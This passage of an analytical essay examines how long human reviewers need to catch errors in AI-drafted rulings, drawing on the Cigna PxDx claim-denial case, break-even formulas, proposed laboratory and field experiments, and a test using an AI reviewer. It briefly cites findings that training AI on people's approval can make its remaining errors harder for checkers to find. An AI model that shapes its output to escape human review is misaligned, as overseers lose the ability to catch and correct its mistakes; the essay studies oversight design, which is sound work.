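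In a court filing, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. If a mismatch in the codes always justified a denial, q would be close to zero and the doctors would have almost nothing to find at any speed.

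An independent reviewer found that at least one denial was wrong. Cigna had refused to pay for a patient's $350 vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. The reviewer then read the patient's medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors using PxDx saw no patient records, and Cigna's list in the court filing doesn't mention them. If an error shows only in the medical record, a doctor who never opens it can't catch the error in 1.2 seconds or in ten minutes.

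The size of L depends on whose losses count. A wrongful denial could mean a $350 loss or months of appeals for the patient. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so most wrongful denials would cause the insurer no later work. A doctor who caught one would add a bill to be paid. Cigna says the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and its doctors have no incentive to deny claims. Even so, an organisation that counts only its own losses will set L too low when its errors harm other people. Bartolucci and Vivo similarly warn that AI looks cheaper than it is when escaped errors fall on customers or auditors.

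Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed their main claim, for denial of benefits, but let some of them pursue claims for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes this to Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate whether care is needed. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, and *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed October 29 for their request to represent a wider class. The court has not yet decided how long the doctors spent or whether that was long enough.

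### Deterrence and responsibility

One objection to all this arithmetic is that a check can prevent errors as well as find them, because people take more care when they expect someone to look. The formula can include this. Let q₀ be the error rate if nobody checks and q₁ the rate when someone does. Each error prevented saves the full 600 minutes, so the net value is

v(t) = (q₀ − q₁) × 600 + q₁·p(t) × 590 − t.

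The check at 24 drafts an hour lost 1.4 minutes per draft when 2% were wrong. It would break even if its existence deterred enough errors to lower the error rate to about 1.75%, so a small deterrent effect could justify a check that finds almost no errors.

But deterrence needs someone to deter, and the AI tool won't take more care just because a referee might read its draft. The company that sells the tool might test it more thoroughly, or the employee who runs it might supply better documents, if they expect to suffer for any errors found. Their incentive depends on p(t), so a check that finds nothing will stop deterring them once they realise that it finds nothing. An office could also train the tool on the referees' corrections. That might lower q, but Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that training on people's approval can instead make the remaining errors harder to find.

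Deterrence doesn't require checking every draft. With a two-minute start-up time, a referee who spends 2.5 minutes on each draft finds about 10% of errors. A referee who picks one draft in ten at random and spends 20 minutes on it also finds about 10% of all errors, but averages two minutes per draft. The selection has to be unpredictable. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that if reviewers skip everything below a fixed risk level, people who want to avoid review can aim just below it.

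A check also assigns responsibility, since somebody has to sign. This can add value by making the referee look harder, but a p(t) measured at work already includes any extra errors found this way, so the office shouldn't count them twice. If the signature doesn't change how anyone works, it doesn't reduce errors and only changes who is blamed for them.

Reviewers also need enough time to take responsibility for what they sign. Naito's limit on volume is that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs can't exceed the reviewers' available hours. A referee handling twelve drafts an hour signs 96 in an eight-hour day. If a proper check takes 6.3 minutes, those drafts need about ten hours, so the referee can't check them all properly that day, even if held responsible for them.

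The formula can't account for a right to a human decision. The patients suing Cigna argue that California law requires licensed physicians, not computers, to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. If a court agreed, an insurer would have to give doctors enough time to judge every claim, even if its software made too few errors for their review to pay for itself.

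## Experiments that would measure the break-even rate

To measure the break-even rate, a researcher has to give people the same faulty documents at several imposed reading speeds and count both the errors they find and the sound passages they wrongly flag. *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text* (Flores Cruz, 2026) reports part of this experiment. Readers saw AI-generated passages at 100, 300 or 600 words a minute. At those speeds, a 500-word ruling would take 5 minutes, 100 seconds or 50 seconds. Readers at 100 words a minute caught more inconsistencies than those at 600, but they were also readier to call something inconsistent. Speed had no detectable effect on how well readers told inconsistent passages from consistent ones.

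The slower readers may therefore have found more errors only because they objected more often. The hit rates alone would not have revealed this.

Other recent studies are further from measuring the break-even rate. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judging whether content was true were right 74.1% of the time when they took more than 34 seconds and 67.3% when they took less. They chose their own pace, so the slower judgments may have come from more careful people, and the paper reports the difference as exploratory. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly gave 393 people either enough time or too little, but they reasoned through a problem, with or without an AI system's help, rather than checking AI output.

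### The laboratory experiment

Suppose a researcher recruits people who check documents for a living, such as benefit referees, and gives them 500-word rulings in which the researcher knows every error. The experiment varies five things:

| What varies | Levels | Premise it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Time per ruling | 30 seconds, 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes | Detection depends on time |
| Kind of error | Visible, contradiction, lookup, omission | People find AI errors by the same process |
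| True author of the text | Person or AI | People find AI errors by the same process |
| Share of rulings with an error | 2%, 10%, 50% | The error rate doesn't change detection |
| Stated author | Person or AI | People look as hard as before |

People already work at paces across this range. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports that radiologists given an AI-written preliminary report read a chest X-ray in 19.8 seconds. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, radiologists checking 100 written reports for errors took 109 to 193 seconds per report.

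The screen should show each ruling for exactly the assigned time and then let the participant answer without a time limit, so that typing speed doesn't count as checking time. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) did this in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showing pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026), by contrast, people had 15 seconds to find a word that didn't match a picture, and the researchers recorded late answers as missing. Excluding these answers can exaggerate the detection rate. If someone finds 40 of 100 errors and runs out of time on another 20, dropping those 20 raises the measured rate from 40% to 50%.

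Participants should also mark the faulty passage and correct it. A flag on a faulty ruling would then count as a hit only if the participant found the real error, and a correction to a sound passage would count as a false alarm. For lookup errors, participants need access to the regulations, and the software should log whether they open them.

Each participant should work at only one error rate, because suspicion learned at one rate can carry over to the next. The researcher can tell them the rate, as Hua and colleagues truthfully told participants that their face-recognition system was right 92.3% of the time. But people may not act on the rate they are told or shown. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that failed one, three or five times in ten tasks. Participants then bid for the chance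 to use the tool to win 50 cents. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, so five times as many failures lowered the bids by only about a fifth. Bids also depend on how well people think they can instruct the tool. Still, the researcher should ask participants what error rate they expect, because that expectation would affect how hard they look.

### Separating the error from the text around it

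AI drafts might be harder to check because the AI makes harder errors or because its fluent prose hides errors of any sort. To separate these explanations, the researcher needs a human-written and an AI-written ruling on each case, plus a collection of errors that people and the AI tool really made. Each error then goes into both rulings. The detection rates at two minutes might look like this (invented figures):

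| | In human-written text | In AI-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Errors people made | 60% | 50% |
| Errors the AI made | 35% | 25% |

Comparing only human errors in human text with AI errors in AI text would show a gap of 35 points. The full table shows that 25 of those points come from the source of the errors and 10 from the source of the text.

Transplanted errors can stand out because their style doesn't match the surrounding text. The researcher can ask a separate group to guess which passage was altered, without looking for mistakes, then rewrite any error that the group locates too often.

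The researcher should assign the stated author at random, regardless of who wrote the text. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) offers a model. Its experiment randomly assigned 505 people to five conditions, in which identical news comments carried a human label, an AI label, one of two mixed labels or no label. Each person saw comments with and without logical fallacies. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score attributed to either a person or an AI. Flores Cruz found no significant effect of stated authorship on hits, sensitivity or bias, so a researcher short of participants could drop this factor first.

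One arm should have no human check. It takes no checking time because it uses the drafts as they were before anyone read them. Auditors who don't know which drafts were checked then count the errors in all the final documents, including any that participants introduced. If 10% of unchecked drafts contain an error and 7% of those checked for two minutes do, each check removes 0.03 errors on average. A check then breaks even if removing an error saves about 67 minutes (2/0.03).

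In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment to work out when AI should decide alone and when it should assist a person. People put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high. A researcher should therefore compare checked and unchecked drafts separately at each level of the tool's confidence, because a check may be worthwhile only on drafts where that confidence is low.

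### Fitting the curve

For each seeded error, let y be 1 if the participant found it and 0 if not. The researcher looks for the values of t0, κ and A that make the observed pattern of finds and misses most probable, which means making this sum over all the errors as large as possible:

Σ [y ln p(t) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p(t))].

The shortest times mostly determine the start-up time t0, and the middle ones κ. The longest times determine the ceiling A, but eight minutes may not be long enough. If κ is five minutes and t0 is zero, a checker reaches only 80% of the ceiling in eight minutes, so a slow search could be mistaken for a low ceiling. Some participants should have 25 minutes, in which they would reach 99% of the ceiling.

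Short inspection times are the quickest to test and can be the most informative. At long inspection times, a curve with a two-minute start-up time and a κ of five minutes is almost identical to one with no start-up time and a κ of six minutes. At two minutes, the first curve gives a detection rate of zero and the second gives 28%. If the second curve is correct, participants given two minutes have only about a 1 in 800 chance of missing every one of 20 seeded errors.

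The researcher should publish the criteria for transfer before collecting any data:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Detection is at least 5 points higher at 8 minutes than at 30 seconds, with no more false alarms | The difference is clearly under 5 points, or comes only from flagging more of everything |
| Shape | A curve fitted at 30 seconds and 2, 8 and 25 minutes predicts detection at 1 and 4 minutes to within 5 points | The prediction is off by more than 5 points, or a straight line predicts better |
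| Numbers | The curve for human errors in human text predicts detection of AI errors in AI text to within 5 points at every time | The prediction is off by more than 5 points at any time |

The five-point limit is a judgement, and an office whose errors have very serious consequences might want a stricter one. Results too imprecise to meet either standard would leave the claim open. The lack of a significant difference between two curves doesn't show that they are the same. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, seeing a wrong answer from the system cut participants' accuracy by 44% at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten, compared with their accuracy before they saw it. The differences between speeds weren't significant, but Hua and colleagues warn that each participant saw only two system errors at each speed.

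If two detection rates are both truly 50%, an experiment needs about 1,700 errors of each type for an 80% chance of showing that the rates are within five percentage points of each other.

### The number of errors needed

Estimating a single detection rate takes fewer errors. The 95% margin of error on a rate p measured from n errors is about 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is 50%. Setting the margin to five points gives n = 1.96² × 0.25/0.05², or 385 errors. The number of rulings, and the hours spent reading them, depend on how rare the errors are:

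| Rulings with an error | Rulings needed at each speed | Hours at 2 minutes each | Hours for all five speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 770 | 26 | 199 |
| 10% | 3,850 | 128 | 995 |
| 2% | 19,250 | 642 | 4,973 |
| 1% | 38,500 | 1,283 | 9,946 |

The five factors make 240 combinations. Measuring each to within five points would take nearly 99,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for 50 people. But each error provides information about several factors. A wrong section number in an AI-written ruling, seen for two minutes, counts towards the estimates for lookup errors, for AI text and for that speed. If the researcher divides 385 errors at one speed equally among the four kinds, the margin for each kind is about ten points.

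These figures treat every find or miss as independent. But some people are better checkers than others, so 20 results from one person provide less information than one result from each of 20 people. If each person checks m errors and the correlation between two of their results is ρ, the experiment needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many errors. With 20 errors a person and a correlation of 0.1, 385 errors become about 1,120. Ignoring this correlation makes results look too precise. In Lijo's simulated studies with 16 workers, 95% confidence intervals that treated their tasks as independent contained the true value only 88% of the time.

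The experiments also need a variety of errors. In Hua and colleagues' study, 129 participants gave 774 answers on face pairs that the system got wrong, but there were only six such pairs. Recruiting more participants would have told the researchers more about those six pairs but very little about any others.

### What the shortcuts distort

The easiest way to save time is to use a higher proportion of faulty documents, but people who meet an error every few minutes may search more carefully than people who meet one a day. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), 24 people judged 15 AI answers, seven of which had planted errors. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, three radiologists checked 300 reports that all contained errors. This saves time, but it cannot measure how often the radiologists would have objected to a sound report. In the mammogram experiment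 by Dratsch and colleagues, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the experiment's figures directly to practice.

A compromise is to measure all five speeds at error rates of 50% and 10%, but only two speeds, 30 seconds and two minutes, at 2%. That takes about 2,000 hours before allowing for clustering, instead of nearly 6,200. But if the rarity of errors mainly weakens attention during long checks, this design omits the speeds where the effect would show.

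Pooling results from many checkers also saves time, because nobody has to check hundreds of faulty rulings, but the average of exponential curves with different κs isn't exponential. Suppose everyone has a ceiling of 1 and no start-up time, but κ is two minutes for half the checkers and twenty for the rest. Together they find 12%, 22%, 36%, 52% and 66% of errors at the five speeds. A single exponential with a κ of 2.6 minutes and a ceiling of 0.68 matches all five to within about a percentage point. The researcher would conclude that people can't find a third of the errors, when the same checkers would find 89% of them in 30 minutes. To avoid this mistake, the researcher should have each person work at every speed, in random order, and let κ differ between people when fitting the curve.

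### AI reviewers as a rehearsal

Lijo has run a small experiment of this sort with an AI system as the checker. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, reviewed briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Each brief had one wrong figure or none. The companies had filed their accounts after the models' training data was collected, so the reviewer couldn't have memorised the answers. It could check a figure only with a lookup tool, which showed one line of a company's accounts at a time and recorded every use. Nine lookups were enough to check every figure in a brief.

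The first test fixed the number of lookups, with 25 faulty drafts at each level:

| Lookups | Errors caught | Exponential with κ = 3.1 lookups | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 32% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 48% | 62% | 33% |
| 9 | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Lijo found that the exponential fitted only slightly better than a straight line, and the margin of error on the two middle results is nearly 20 points. The exponential also can't be exactly right, because it never reaches 100%, whereas a reviewer who looks up every line does.

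The other tests let the reviewer choose how much to check. The prompt set the time lost at three minutes per lookup and ten hours per missed error, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, 96% of its reviews used either no lookups or all nine, and it switched from none to all nine between error rates of 2% and 5%. A simple model in which the checker gradually spends longer as errors become more common fits the average of these reviews but doesn't fit any individual review.

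Lijo then used 40 drafts, 12 of them faulty, and told the reviewer that the error rate was 3% instead of the true 30%. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, or three-quarters of the faulty ones, compared with none when the reviewer was given the true rate. The reviewer corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so it missed errors only when it didn't look up such a line. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified helped only slightly, lowering the share of briefs with a wrong figure to 17.5%.

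Researchers could copy much of this design with people. Lijo set the true and stated error rates separately, had an exact record of the right answers, and fixed the hypotheses and analysis before the main run. The log of lookups also showed whether an error was missed because the checker didn't look or because it looked and didn't notice. A log of which regulations a referee opened would show the same.

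But the experiment isn't direct evidence about people, as Lijo stresses. The reviewer never got tired, and it followed costs written into its prompt. A person might also open the right regulation and misread it. The test with true error rates had no faulty drafts at the 2% rate and only one at the 5% rate, so it couldn't show whether the reviewer missed more errors when they were rare.

The reviewer in Lijo's experiment caught 89% of the seeded errors that used another company's figure, and between 44% and 67% of each other kind. A figure copied from another company appears twice in the brief, which makes the error easier to spot and would do so for human reviewers too. Lijo had planned to compare the seeded errors with natural ones, but the model that wrote the drafts made no errors in 140 briefs.

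### A trial in a live queue

A laboratory experiment can't show how people respond to a queue and a quota over months, so the office needs a field trial too. Each team could work at quotas of 6, 12 and 24 drafts an hour, for a month each, in random order. The whole team should have the same quota at any given time, since one slow referee in a shared queue leaves more drafts for the others.

Auditors would then check a random sample of finished rulings from each quota, without knowing which quota or referee a ruling came from. Suppose 2% of the tool's drafts are wrong and referees have a two-minute start-up time and a κ of five minutes. Errors would remain in about 1.8% of rulings at 24 an hour, 1.1% at 12 and 0.4% at 6. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the fastest and slowest quotas, auditors would need to check about 870 rulings from each. They would need about 4,600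 from each to have the same chance of distinguishing 24 an hour from 12. Differences between teams would increase both sample sizes.

The office can estimate the error rate with no human check by auditing a sample of drafts before referees see them, so nobody has to receive an unchecked ruling. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes an automated system that has reviewed over 535,000 code changes so that they don't have to wait for a human reviewer. The median review took 35% less time than for changes that people reviewed. But the system handles changes it rates as low-risk, and Meta did not assign them at random, so the comparison can't show what human review would have added. An office could learn that by sending a random share of its low-risk drafts to referees anyway.

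### Consent and seeded errors

The office should tell referees that it is testing quotas and that some drafts may be tests, but not which ones. An independent body should approve the trial, because employees may find it hard to refuse to take part. The researchers should withhold individual scores from managers, since a referee who fears discipline may check more carefully than usual. If the office varies the label on a draft, it will sometimes mislead referees about who wrote it, so it should explain this afterwards. Anthis and colleagues obtained ethics approval and consent before their experiment and debriefed participants at the end.

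The claimants haven't agreed to take part in an experiment, and a faster quota could make them lose their benefits. The office should therefore test only its current speeds or slower ones, and correct any error the auditors find. Fast reviewing may already be common. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 42% of 317 respondents felt pressure to speed up their reviews more often than before AI was involved, and 13% felt it less often.

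Seeded errors are also dangerous because a referee who misses one will sign the ruling. The office should plant errors only in copies of cases and have its software automatically block those copies from release. Suppose 50 referees each check 96 drafts a day, 3% of the drafts have seeded errors, and referees miss 55% of them. They will sign about 79 faulty copies a day. Even if the block fails only once in a thousand times, a claimant will receive a ruling with a planted error about every two and a half weeks. An office that trains its tool on signed rulings must also exclude these copies from the training data, or the tool will learn the planted errors.

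### Learning and new models

Over the first few weeks of a trial, referees may learn the layout of the drafts, which shortens t0, and the tool's usual mistakes, which lowers κ. They may also get used to seeing sound drafts and stop looking for errors. Yu and colleagues followed reviewers for up to 207 days and couldn't tell whether people were growing careless or the AI's code was improving. Seeding errors of fixed difficulty at a steady rate would help to separate these two explanations. If referees catch a smaller share of those errors over time, their checking has got worse, regardless of any change in the tool.

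Habits may also last from one month to the next, so a team that has just spent a month at 24 drafts an hour may keep skimming when the quota drops to six. The office can exclude the first week or two after each change from the main comparison and check whether the order of the quotas affected the results.

The tool may also be updated during the trial. The office would then have to compare quotas within each version to separate the effect of the quota from that of the update, so it should keep one version throughout if the supplier allows it. If an update halves the tool's error rate, a later trial needs about twice as many audited rulings to detect the same difference in the share of errors caught.

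The overall error rate can change overnight, but the office can measure it again by auditing new drafts. Detection rates for particular kinds of error probably change more slowly, because they depend partly on the people and the documents. Suppose the tool makes equal numbers of contradictions and lookup errors, and referees working at a certain pace find 80% of the contradictions and 20% of the lookup errors, or 50% overall. If an update removes three-quarters of the contradictions and none of the lookup errors, the office can predict without repeating the whole trial that the overall detection rate will fall to 32%.

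That prediction assumes that the new version's contradictions are as easy to find as the old version's. Wen and colleagues found that training can make errors of the same kind harder to notice, so the assumption may not hold. After each update, the office should collect some of the new version's errors, put them into copies of old cases and test how well referees find them at two or three speeds, including the fastest one they use.
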